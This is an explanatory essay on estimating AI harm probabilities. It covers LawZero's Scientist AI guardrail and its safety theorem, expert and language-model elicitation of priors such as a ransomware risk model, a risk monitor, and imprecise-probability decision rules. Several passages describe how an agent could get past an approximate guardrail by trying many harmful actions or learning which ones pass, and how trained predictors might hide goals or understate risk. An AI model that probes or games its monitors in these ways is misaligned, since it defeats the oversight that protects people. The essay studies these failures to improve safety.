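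Finding the theory that predicts the most harm is a separate problem. A random sample of 100 theories from the posterior in the table would miss D about 13% of the time. Bengio suggests sampling theories on the assumption that the action did harm, which weights each theory by its posterior probability times the probability of harm it predicts. D then makes up 48% of the sample instead of 2%. Failing to find a dangerous theory still doesn't prove that none exists, and Bengio would prefer a mathematical proof where a network can construct one.

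He worries most about a *missing mode*, a theory with a high posterior to which the network gives almost no weight. Sampling from the network won't reveal the error, because the network almost never produces that theory. The opposite error, giving weight to a theory that the data rule out, only makes the guardrail too cautious. His remedy is to have the network read what people have written. A published theory can be described briefly by citing the publication, so a prior that favours short descriptions gives it a good weight. The guardrail would then miss only theories that people have missed too. This would be a considerable achievement, but it would help least with harms that nobody has imagined.

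A complete theory of the world may be too large to handle. When people worry about a risky decision, they rely on a partial explanation of how it could go wrong, and Bengio and colleagues hope to derive bounds from such explanations. These bounds might also remove the need for a prior that contains a complete and correct model. The paper leaves open how to derive them.

Approximation also makes the guardrail easier to beat. The exact version of Proposition 4.5 covers every possible action at once, so an agent gains nothing by proposing many harmful actions in the hope that one will pass. But if an approximate guardrail wrongly passes 1% of harmful actions, and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes 100 different ones has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A capable agent could improve its chances by learning which harmful actions the guardrail wrongly passes.

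## Scientist AI: a posterior learned from text

The harm bounds in the last section start from a posterior that nobody can compute. Scientist AI is a plan to train a neural network to approximate one. It comes from LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, and its core is a network called the *Predictor*. A user asks for the probability of a statement y in a context x, both written in ordinary language, mathematics or code. The answer should be close to

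P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

where P_0 is the prior and D_n is a fixed dataset of n records. LawZero's researchers set out the design, and a mathematical case for its safety, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

Today's language models learn to continue text as a person would, and then to give answers that people approve of. Bengio's team fears that this training can give a model goals that nobody specified, which can give it a reason to understate a risk. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that making a system honest requires changing only the training objective and the way the data is processed. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, compares the Predictor to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather. The comparison fits the way the Predictor is trained, but unlike a weather forecast, the Predictor's answers can affect the events they are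 about.

### Claims and facts

Before training, LawZero would convert every source into two kinds of records. Direct measurements, computation outputs and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a *communication act*, which records only that a named source made a claim at a certain time and place. For example, when the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth is accelerating upward, the dataset records that the Society wrote this, but the Predictor should give the claim itself a very low probability.

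For example, a manufacturer might state that its new battery is safe when the prior probability that it is unsafe is 10%. If manufacturers say this whether or not it is true, the statement is no evidence and the risk stays at 10%. If they say it 99% of the time when it is true and only 5% of the time when it is false, the risk falls to about 0.6%. If a dataset recorded the claim as a fact, the estimated risk would be zero. The estimate therefore depends on a prior about how honest manufacturers are, and data can improve that prior only if other records show which of their past claims were true.

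The paper specifies what this conversion must achieve but gives no finished procedure. Mistakes could be serious, because a false claim recorded as fact in the dataset rules out every hypothesis that contradicts it.

### Explanations that nobody observed

With so few records of plain fact, the network would get little training in judging whether statements are true. A second trained model, the *Explainer*, provides this training by proposing unobserved statements that could account for a record. If the record is of someone claiming X, the proposed statements must include "X is true". The Predictor gives each proposed statement a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities so that they help explain the records.

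The Explainer can also improve an answer when the system is in use. The Predictor draws truth values for the proposed statements, estimates the probability of harm for each draw, and averages the estimates. For example, suppose a software update has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor. The probability of harm is 50% with the backdoor and 0.1% without it, so the correct average is about 0.6%. If the system makes only ten draws, there is about a 90% chance that none includes the backdoor, in which case the estimate is 0.1%.

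An exact posterior would give 0.6% without the Explainer, because averaging over an extra statement can't change a correct probability. The Explainer adds no evidence, but it is useful because the network's direct answers will be imperfect.

The method also requires the network to interpret "X is true" as people ordinarily do. The network might instead learn it as "informed people would say X", a confusion like the one between harm and the record of harm in the last section. LawZero's researchers expect it to learn the ordinary meaning, because one fact about the world can explain measurements, translations and the claims of many unrelated sources, but they list this as an assumption to test. The difference matters most when all the experts are wrong about a hazard.

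### The guardrail in log-odds

Ordinary code outside the network, called the *Scaffold*, decides whether to release an answer. It applies the log-odds rule from the last section to a harm H that the designers have named, using the Predictor's probabilities. The *log-odds* of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and the Scaffold withholds the answer if

log-odds(H if released) − log-odds(H if withheld) ≥ α

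where the designers choose the threshold α.

Suppose a customer asks whether two cleaning products are safe to store together, and the probability of harm is 1 in 10,000 if the system withholds its answer. Under the ordinary hypothesis, releasing the answer doesn't change this probability. Under the hazard hypothesis, the answer is dangerously misleading and raises the probability to 10%. No data distinguish the two hypotheses, so the posterior weight of the hazard hypothesis equals its prior weight. When α is 1, the system withholds any answer that multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more.

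| Weight on the hazard hypothesis | Harm if released | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.1 in 10,000 | 0.10 | Release |
| 0.1% | 2 in 10,000 | 0.69 | Release |
| 1% | 11 in 10,000 | 2.40 | Withhold |

The decision changes at a weight of about 0.17%, and few people could defend a prior that precisely.

Log-odds also differ from expected loss. With the same α, the system withholds an answer that raises the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 but releases one that raises it from 10% to 20%, although the second answer adds 500 times as much probability of harm. Designers who care about expected losses would want a lower α for harms that are already likely.

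Some answers are self-fulfilling. Suppose a bank has a 90% chance of failing if the system publishes a forecast above 50%, and a 10% chance otherwise. A published forecast of either 10% or 90% would then be correct. The Scaffold has to choose between them using an explicit, auditable rule, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes a tie-break that leaves the Scaffold no discretion.

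The Scaffold also needs a margin for the network's errors. If the network's answers are within one percentage point of the posterior, a system that must block every risk above 5% can block everything it estimates at above 4%. A margin works much less well for rare harms. In the last row of the table, an estimate that is 0.1 percentage points too low hides the hazard completely, but a margin of that size would make the system withhold all three answers. LawZero's researchers leave measuring the network's error to future work. Their accuracy claim also covers only typical questions, so it offers little protection against an AI that searches for actions the Predictor misjudges.

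### What the safety theorem covers

The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* concerns the possibility that training produces a Predictor whose errors combine to let some harm past the guardrail. The paper calls a Predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H over the whole period of use by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. Both probabilities of H come from the ideal posterior P_n.

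The proof sorts all possible Predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from P_n. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, for example, the probability would be at most 0.1%. The proof takes a few lines because it assumes that C is finite. The hard part is showing that C and R are small, and nobody can compute either directly. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the chance of a dangerous result as "extremely small" under stated conditions, but the paper doesn't derive a figure for any real system.

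The argument for a small C is that training never rewards a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so nothing pushes it towards dangerous ones. This is an advantage over training on human approval.

The argument for a small R is weaker. LawZero's researchers imagine a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged 100 replies to each. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The researchers call this number illustrative and say the theorem doesn't assume independence. But real errors would be closely related. A single false belief, such as that flattery never harms vulnerable people, could produce all 10,000 errors, and the share of Predictors that hold it could be much closer to 1%.

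A guardrail for another AI can also fail without any such belief. An untrained network, for example, might give every harm a probability near 50%. The researchers suggest that starting near 50% may help, since the network then doesn't give harms a low probability. But the guardrail compares two probabilities, and if both are about 50%, it detects no rise in risk and approves every reply from the chatbot. If the chatbot is harmful, most Predictors in that band could therefore be dangerous, and R would be close to 1. Training should soon move the network out of this band, but the theorem uses the worst band.

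The Scientist AI proposal includes a way to test this claim. Other people could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though finding none would not prove it.

### Safe according to the posterior

If P_n misses a hazard, a Predictor that also misses it counts as safe. LawZero's researchers say their theorems don't settle whether P_n captures the relevant hazards. The theorems also don't cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or harm by people who misuse an honest Predictor.

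The overall safety case also needs *guardrail adequacy*, the condition that a system using the exact posterior behind the guardrail would itself stay within the limit on total risk. Checking each answer doesn't guarantee this. Suppose α is 0.1 and the system releases 100 answers, each of which raises the log-odds of the same harm by 0.05. Every answer passes, but if the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 5, which takes the probability of harm from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5%. Designers could divide a total limit among the answers, but they would first have to show how the answers' effects combine. Because the probabilities in this condition also come from P_n, meeting it gives no assurance about hazards that P_n misses.

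### What a neutral prior leaves open

The prior covers causal models of the world, each a program that specifies what causes what. Every model gets some weight, and shorter programs get more, much as in Solomonoff's prior. The researchers also assume realizability, on the grounds that programs of unlimited length can express every known scientific theory. They call the prior *neutral* if its weights don't depend on whether the resulting Predictor would bring about an outcome somebody wants or fears.

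A neutral prior isn't necessarily cautious. Suppose the hazard hypothesis about the cleaning products takes 10 more bits to write down than the ordinary one. Its weight is then about 0.1%, and the system releases the answer. In another language it might take only 6 more bits. Its weight would then be about 1.5%, and the system would withhold the answer. Both priors are neutral, because neither language was chosen with the outcome in mind.

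LawZero's researchers also expect mechanisms that could sustain a complicated harm to make up only a small part of the prior, because most mechanisms lack the necessary structure. They use this expectation to support their claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. But it also means the guardrail needs substantial evidence before it assigns a significant probability to a complicated harm.

A developer could deliberately choose prior weights or select data that make a harmful product look safe. Training would faithfully reproduce the resulting posterior, and the theorem would still hold. The researchers assume that no one does this, and their formal test of neutrality would not detect it. A Predictor passes the test, called *consequence-invariance*, if its answers stay the same when we swap futures that are interchangeable under the prior. The exact posterior passes under any prior, including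 a rigged one, because the test compares only futures that are already interchangeable under that prior.

Paul Christiano's argument about the universal prior raises a related worry that hypotheses containing hostile agents could dominate the posterior. The researchers reply that a posterior can contain a model of a hostile agent without being one. They add that people could discover such a hypothesis by reading the Explainer's statements, and that the hypothesis would make the guardrail more cautious because the posterior would assign a higher probability to the agent doing harm. This is a good reply if the agent is a criminal or a rogue AI in our own world. In Christiano's scenario, however, the hostile agents control the forecast and could make a harmful action look safe.

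### Finite data and limited computing

The researchers accept that data are finite and that nobody can compute the exact posterior. They say their accuracy claims hold in the limit as data and computing power increase, and that short of that limit the system can use wide margins and withhold answers when it is uncertain. They also argue that approximation errors don't create pressure in training toward a Predictor that steers events in the world.

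The last point seems right, but a Predictor with no hidden aims can still underestimate a risk. Wide margins and more computing power deal only with the gap between the network and P_n. Bringing P_n closer to the truth takes informative data, and for an unprecedented harm there may be none. The design also requires future events to follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones. This is reasonable for the laws of physics, but it leaves open which mechanisms a new technology will set off.

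### Critics and progress

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), which responds to an earlier version of Scientist AI, argues that a guardrail can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI, and that if the guardrail is as capable as the AI, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted AI. One possible answer is to build agents from the Predictor and auditable code, but LawZero has left their safety to later work. A forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, predicts that the system would suffer the same alignment failures as AI agents and doubts that the method would work in theory or in practice. *AI Safety* (2026) is more favourable, treating the Predictor as a useful component of a larger system that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

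No published evaluation of a working Scientist AI had been found by late November 2026. The July paper contains no experiments. The only experimental study on LawZero's research page in November tested whether existing language models can detect noise added to their internal activations, and found that they often can. It did not test a Predictor or its risk estimates.

LawZero now has far more money and computing power for such tests. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components. In September, Canada and Germany committed 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Be Giant's November magazine article *How to keep AI in check* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

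A smaller experiment could be done before a complete system exists. The design calls for training the Predictor from scratch, but LawZero's researchers suggest fine-tuning an existing language model with the same objective and the same two kinds of record, then checking whether it becomes safer and more accurate.

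## Experts and language models as sources of a prior

Scientist AI would learn its probabilities from a large body of text. A developer who needs an estimate sooner can ask experts instead, which may be the only option for a harm with no record. The nuclear industry has long relied on expert judgement for this reason, and researchers have developed procedures that reduce the most common errors in it.

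### How to ask for a prior

Few experts can write down a probability distribution, but most can answer questions about its *quantiles*, the values that a quantity stays below with a given probability. In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest values. Experts answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group, and then answer alone again.

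An analyst then fits a curve to the answers. Suppose an expert thinks that hackers who have entered a small firm's network spread through it 65% of the time, and is 90% sure that the true figure is between 50% and 80%. A beta distribution with a = 18 and b = 10 peaks at 65% and puts 90% of its weight between about 49% and 78%, close to the expert's range. The opinion counts for as much as 28 observed attempts. Fitting a curve also adds beliefs the expert never stated, a problem that conservative Bayesian inference avoids.

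Experts disagree, so the analyst also has to pool their answers, and the pooling method can determine whether the AI acts. Suppose one expert puts a risk at 1 in 2,000 and another puts it at 1 in 200,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 4,000, while the geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is 1 in 20,000. If the AI may act only when the risk is below 1 in 10,000, it can proceed only if the analyst uses the geometric mean.

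Analysts can choose between experts by testing them. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts also answer questions from their field whose answers the analyst already knows, and the analyst gives more weight to those who do well. If an expert gives 90% ranges for ten such quantities and only five contain the right answer, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 600 tests. But the test questions have to resemble the real one, and nobody has answered questions about unprecedented catastrophes to test experts on. Skill at estimating common events may not carry over to such catastrophes.

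### A ransomware estimate

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, apply this kind of elicitation to the misuse of AI. Their team, from the organisation SaferAI, divides a field of risk into scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Cybersecurity gave 560 combinations, of which they modelled nine. For each scenario they estimate

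yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The nine models appear in a companion report, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. One covers gangs that break into small and medium-sized firms, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. The team used industry surveys, police data and expert review to estimate the damage without AI. They estimated that 10 such gangs would each make 200 attempts a year, that 6.4% of attempts would succeed, and that each success would cause about $0.8 million of damage. Multiplying these estimates gives $102 million of damage a year.

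The 6.4% comes from multiplying the success probabilities of nine steps, each of which can fail, such as getting into the network, gaining an administrator's privileges and encrypting the files. Each probability assumes that the attack has got that far. The average step succeeds about 74% of the time. If every step succeeded 80% of the time, the whole attack would succeed 13% of the time, twice as often. Small errors in the same direction can therefore produce a large error in the result.

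The team next estimates how AI changes these numbers. Nobody has measured this directly, so the team uses two *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The researchers rank the tasks by difficulty and pick five from each benchmark. They then ask experts to suppose that an AI can solve every task up to a given one, and to estimate each factor for attackers who have full use of that AI.

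Some of these questions are very hard to answer. The team links the size of ransom payments to Cybench because some of the benchmark's puzzles involve encryption, but acknowledges that payments probably have little to do with either benchmark. The expert's answer is then close to a pure opinion. The resulting estimate depends on a benchmark score, but the score isn't used as data in the sense of Bayes' rule, because nobody has worked out how probable it would be under rival hypotheses about harm. The experts supply the link between score and harm directly, so the estimate is still a prior.

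### Combining the answers

The team combines the estimates by *Monte Carlo simulation*, or repeated random sampling. For each sample, a computer picks an expert at random, with every expert equally likely, then draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values together. Taking all the values in a sample from the same expert keeps related opinions together, so if an expert expects both many attackers and frequent attacks, both estimates enter the same product.

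The model leaves out other connections, such as the likelihood that more criminals will probably attempt attacks if attacks become more likely to succeed. Such links can greatly affect how far off the estimate could be. If each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low, the product could be off by about nine times in either direction when the errors are independent, and by 81 times when they all move together.

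The team approached 43 human experts, and nine of them made estimates for the ransomware scenario. Each had to give about 50 estimates, twice. For the other eight scenarios, the team used only simulated experts, which it created by prompting the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. The simulated experts also made estimates for the ransomware scenario, and the table gives their results. "Saturated" means that an AI can solve all the tasks in both benchmarks.

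| Quantity | AI level | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | October 2025 | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Gangs | Saturated | 5 | 18 | 64 |
| Attempts per gang per year | October 2025 | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Attempts per gang per year | Saturated | 72 | 250 | 712 |
| Yearly loss | October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Yearly loss | Saturated | $30 million | $196 million | $2.91 billion |

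For the AI of October 2025, the upper end of the loss range is about 200 times the lower end. The ranges for the two levels of AI overlap almost completely. A regulator who wanted to keep expected losses below $500 million a year could not tell from these figures whether either level of AI meets that limit.

This range describes uncertainty about the average yearly loss, so the loss in a single year could fall well outside it. Murray and colleagues also warn that their method probably underestimates risks where rare events cause most of the damage. In the ransomware model, for example, the team is 95% sure that recovery costs a firm less than $1.5 million. The remaining 5% probability adds $0.1 million to the average if it falls on costs around $2 million, but $2.5 million if it falls on costs around $50 million, which is nearly four times the team's best guess for the whole cost.

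New kinds of attack are even harder. If no amateur hacker has ever attacked a uranium plant, the model starts with zero attackers, and multiplying that by any effect of AI still gives zero. The team says that completely new threats would need a different approach.

### How far to trust the numbers

The researchers sent one expert reviewer twelve probabilities, having secretly falsified three of them along with their justifications, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and shows only that he could spot planted errors. The researchers also tested whether human experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, and found correlations from 0.08 to 0.8, depending on the expert. Murray and colleagues point out that the whole group could still be far from the truth.

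A better test would compare predictions with events. The ransomware model predicts that attacks per gang will rise substantially once AI systems saturate BountyBench, and the team expects the rise to be large enough for security firms to notice. Checking this prediction would at least show whether the model has the direction right, but it would be hard to say what caused any rise, because AI systems and criminals' habits are changing at the same time.

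The team says that nobody should yet use its exact figures to make decisions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of the method's designers, takes a similar view of such numbers in general. It accepts that experts may be the only source for rare and severe risks, but says researchers have barely explored when to use expert estimates of AI risk and what their limits are. Numerical scores can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than they are, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. One risk may also involve many interacting scenarios, and there is little guidance on how to present them all without reducing them to one misleading score.

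These are good reasons to publish the range and the assumptions along with the best guess, but weaker reasons to avoid numbers altogether. A developer who releases a system without a risk estimate still acts as if the risk were acceptable. Giving a figure for each step also lets critics say which one they think is wrong.

### Language models in place of experts

Simulated experts are much cheaper than human ones, but they gave different answers. In the ransomware scenario, their probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, while their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Human experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten, and nobody knows which group was more accurate.

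The simulated experts also varied less among themselves than the human experts did, and their uncertainty, unlike the human experts', didn't grow steadily as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Five personas played by one language model share the same training, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

Some of their answers were inconsistent. They sometimes predicted less help to attackers from an AI that could solve a harder task, although the prompt stated that it could solve all the easier ones too. In two of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk fell when attackers gained access to the AI of 2025. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead or slow down some attackers, but Murray and colleagues found that the width of the ranges also contributed. For quantities without a natural upper limit, the average of the fitted curve is

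(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

Suppose the most likely number of attackers without AI is 10, but it could be anywhere from 5 to 100, which gives an average of about 24. A simulated expert then raises the most likely number to 11 but gives a range of only 8 to 20, so the average falls to 12. The estimated risk halves, despite the higher most likely number, because the expert's range is too narrow.

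In *AutoElicit* (2025), Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi ask a language model to estimate how strongly each input should affect the output of a simple statistical model, and how uncertain that estimate is. They repeat the question in many wordings, mix the answers into one prior, and update it on real data with Bayes' rule. With few data points, these priors often gave much smaller errors than uninformative ones. In one test, which used home sensors to detect urinary tract infections in people with dementia, the prior saved more than six months of labelling work.

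In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) asked three language models to suggest priors for data on heart disease and the strength of concrete. All three models got the direction of every effect right, for example that men have a higher risk of heart disease. But their more specific priors were often overconfident and disagreed with the data. For a harm with no record, there would be no data to check the priors against.

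An agent that takes its prior from a language model can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the model learned in training about 1,000 trials without harm, and gives the prior that would result from updating a uniform prior on them. That prior puts the risk at 1 in 1,002. If the agent then updates on the same trials, its estimate falls to 1 in 2,002.

### Forecasts and updating

Forecasts of real events provide a broader test. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *How Well Can Large Language Models Predict the Future?* (2025) that the best language model in its comparison had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores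 0.25. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested the calibration of five leading models directly, using questions from a prediction market. All five were overconfident, and even the best-calibrated had an average gap of about 12 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy.

Good scores on such questions would be weak evidence of accuracy on rare harms. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000, a forecaster who answers 1 in 1,000 loses less than one millionth of a point of Brier score on average. No realistic test would detect so small a difference, but a tenfold error in the risk estimate can change a decision.

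A language model that also updates the prior needs to follow Bayes' rule. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and was then told which one the user preferred. A Bayesian program improved steadily as it inferred which features, such as price or duration, mattered most to the user. Most of the language models improved little after the first round.

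The researchers then trained language models to imitate the Bayesian program, including its early mistakes. This worked better than training them on the correct answers, probably because the program's guesses show what a reasonable forecaster should believe with little evidence. The improvement also carried over to recommending hotels and products in online shops. But the Bayesian program started with a list of the features that could matter and a suitable prior over the user's preferences. The training taught models to learn from evidence in that setting, but it doesn't provide a prior for a harm nobody has seen. AutoElicit avoids the updating problem by asking the language model only for the prior and using ordinary software to apply Bayes' rule.

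### Learning from a prediction tool

People who use a prediction as evidence also need a view about the data behind it. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) simulates a perfectly Bayesian doctor whose view of that data is wrong. A tool trained on 1,000 past patients predicts how long a new patient will survive. The tool doesn't take the treatment into account, and the doctor can't see its training data. In the first step, the doctor uses the prediction to update beliefs about the past patients and about how well the treatment works. In the second, the doctor chooses a dose of 10 or 20 units, giving the higher dose if they expect it to add more than five months of life.

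In the simulation, each unit adds one month, so the higher dose is right. Past patients received 12 units on average. For a patient of average weight, expected survival is four months plus one month per unit, so the tool predicts 16 months. A doctor who knows the average past dose can infer from this prediction that 12 units added 12 months.

The tool can correct a mistake. A doctor who initially believes that each unit adds only 0.3 months would give the lower dose without the tool. With it, the doctor learns the effect is about one month per unit and gives the higher dose, and the patient gains ten months.

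Suppose the doctor is right about the treatment but believes that past patients received more than 24 units on average. From the prediction of 16 months, the doctor infers that these units added only 12 months, or less than half a month each. Ten more units then appear to add less than five months, so the doctor gives the lower dose, and the patient loses ten months. Without the tool, the doctor would have chosen correctly. Nyberg and colleagues found in their experiments that wrong beliefs about past treatment could make the tool harmful in this way.

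Wrong beliefs about survival apart from treatment mattered much less, because they had to be extreme to change the decision. In this example, the doctor would have to overestimate survival by about six months, when random variation between patients has a standard deviation of only 0.1 months. Including as many as 32 patient characteristics made almost no difference.

Mistakes about the patients' weights became harmful when the tool used a badly chosen formula. Nyberg and colleagues forced its prediction line to pass through zero, so it predicted zero survival time for a patient who weighed nothing. The slope of such a line depends on how heavy the past patients were. If the doctor thinks they averaged about 50 kilograms when they actually averaged 80, the prediction makes the treatment look less than half as effective as it is, and the doctor gives the lower dose.

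The simulations use simple equations, a single prediction and a doctor who reasons perfectly, so they don't show how often real doctors go wrong. The example's belief about the dose is also far from the truth. But because the doctor already reasons perfectly, the simulations do show that better reasoning can't fix the problem. Nyberg and colleagues recommend giving users full documentation of the training data. They also suggest asking users for their priors before a tool goes into use, simulating their decisions, and correcting the beliefs that would cause harm.

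### Monitoring that starts from a prior

Monitoring an AI system after its release can also start from an elicited prior. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor that attributes a system's risk to its datasets, hardware and models. Each component starts with a prior based on a risk rating and knowledge of the field. The monitor predicts how the system will interact with its surroundings, compares the prediction with what happens, and updates its estimate of which component is responsible for any surprise. It can then restrict that component's use.

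A rating gives a useful prior only if components with worse ratings do more harm, and establishing that requires a record of rated components and the harm they caused. Monitoring may not correct an inaccurate rating, because, as Banerjee and Raju acknowledge, behaviour alone may not reveal how much each component contributes to the risk.

Suppose the prior means are one harm per 1,000 uses from the dataset and one from the model, but the system causes four. If the two priors are independent normal distributions, Bayes' rule divides the extra two harms in proportion to the priors' variances. If the dataset's prior has twice the standard deviation of the model's, the dataset is assigned 1.6 of the extra harms and the model 0.4. Swapping the standard deviations reverses the split. The monitor could therefore estimate the total risk accurately and still restrict the wrong component.

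## Sets of priors: deciding when no single prior can be defended

An analyst can keep every prior that nobody can rule out, rather than pool several experts' opinions into one. The analyst then updates each prior with Bayes' rule and reports the lowest and highest risk that result. Statisticians call this approach *imprecise probability*, and Peter Walley wrote its standard text in 1991. In robust Bayesian analysis, a closely related method, the analyst checks how much a conclusion changes as the prior varies over a set. In conservative Bayesian inference, that set contains every prior that satisfies one stated belief.

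The argument for using a range of probabilities is that some evidence is too thin to support an exact number. Elga (2010) gives an example in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, although he rejects the use of ranges. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to see why the probability that toothpaste comes next should be 54% instead of 18% or 91%.

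### A range for the harm-free trials

For a yes-or-no harm, the usual set is the *imprecise beta model*, the two-outcome case of a model that Walley published in 1996. It contains every beta prior whose imaginary trials add up to a fixed number s. The priors differ only in how many of those trials were harmful, from almost none to almost all. After h harms in n real trials, the estimated risk of the next trial runs from

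h ÷ (n + s) to (h + s) ÷ (n + s)

Walley suggested an s of at most 2, according to *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022). The table uses 2.

| Evidence | Lowest risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 clean trials | 0 | 1 in 501 |
| 1,000 clean trials, then one harm | 1 in 1,003 | 1 in 334 |
| 100 harms in 1,000 trials | 9.98% | 10.18% |
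| 20,000 clean trials | 0 | 1 in 10,001 |

After 1,000 clean trials, the risk estimates range from 0 to about 0.002. The highest estimate falls below 1 in 10,000 only after about 20,000 clean trials, twice as many as with the uniform prior.

Unlike the principle of indifference, the imprecise model gives the same starting risk range however the outcomes are described. An agent using the principle of indifference lowers its starting risk from 1/2 to 1/3 when "no harm" is split into "close call" and "uneventful". The philosopher Seamus Bradley argues that some imprecise models do better than single priors on the requirement that descriptions shouldn't matter, and on other requirements.

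Someone still has to choose s, which sets how quickly the range narrows. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) concludes that an agent with s = 2 learns too fast when no failures have occurred. Suppose an agent already knows that the risk is at most 1 in 1,000, so its two imaginary trials include at most 0.002 harmful ones. After only 18 clean trials, its highest estimate is 0.002 ÷ 20, or 1 in 10,000. But an action that does harm once in 1,000 uses would pass 18 trials 98% of the time. One remedy is to let s vary as well. If s can be anything from 2 to 10,000, the same agent needs 90,000 clean trials to bring its highest estimate down to 1 in 10,000.

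### Choosing with a range

Which option is best may depend on which prior in the set is used. Suppose a machine is equally likely to cause harm at full or low power, and the priors put that risk between 0 and 0.002. Full power brings a benefit of 10, and a loss of 8,000 if harm follows. Low power brings a benefit of 3, and a loss of 3,000 if harm follows. At zero risk, full power is better, with an average value of 10 against 3, but at a risk of 0.002 low power is better, with −3 against −6.

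| Option | Risk 0 | Risk 0.001 | Risk 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full power | 10 | 2 | −6 |
| Low power | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four decision rules give four different answers:

- *Maxmin expected utility*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, chooses the option with the best worst case, so the machine stays off.
- The midpoint rule uses the middle of the range and chooses full power.
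- Isaac Levi's rule, in its basic form, permits any option that is best under at least one prior. It permits full power and off, but not low power, which is never best.
- Walley's rule rejects an option only if a single alternative beats it under every prior. It permits all three, because off beats low power only at high risks and full power beats it only at low ones.

Bradley compares the last two rules in his thesis and concludes that decisions under such severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult. The first two rules always give a definite answer here, but in a simple choice between acting and refusing, each is equivalent to using a single prior. With s = 2, the midpoint of the range equals the uniform prior's estimate, and the top equals the estimate from a prior with two imaginary harms. Elga objects to the midpoint rule because evidence too thin to support an exact probability is also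 too thin to support an exact price for a bet.

When options have different worst cases, maxmin can support choices that no single prior does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates this with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". No single prior supports both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. Maxmin supports both because red has a guaranteed chance of 1/3 while blue could have none, and "not red" has a guaranteed chance of 2/3 while "not blue" could have only 1/3. Some economists think people make these choices simply because they suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the odds.

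### Sets that never learn

If a set contains every prior, evidence can't narrow its range of probabilities, which philosophers call *belief inertia*. The earlier agent had two hypotheses, that an action does harm once in 1,000 uses or once in 100,000. Suppose its set includes every possible weight on the worse one. After 1,000 trials without harm, a prior of 73% falls to 50%, but a prior of 99.96% falls only to 99.9%. Every posterior between 0 and 1 still comes from some prior in the set, so the range is as wide as it was at the start, and a million more trials without harm wouldn't narrow it.

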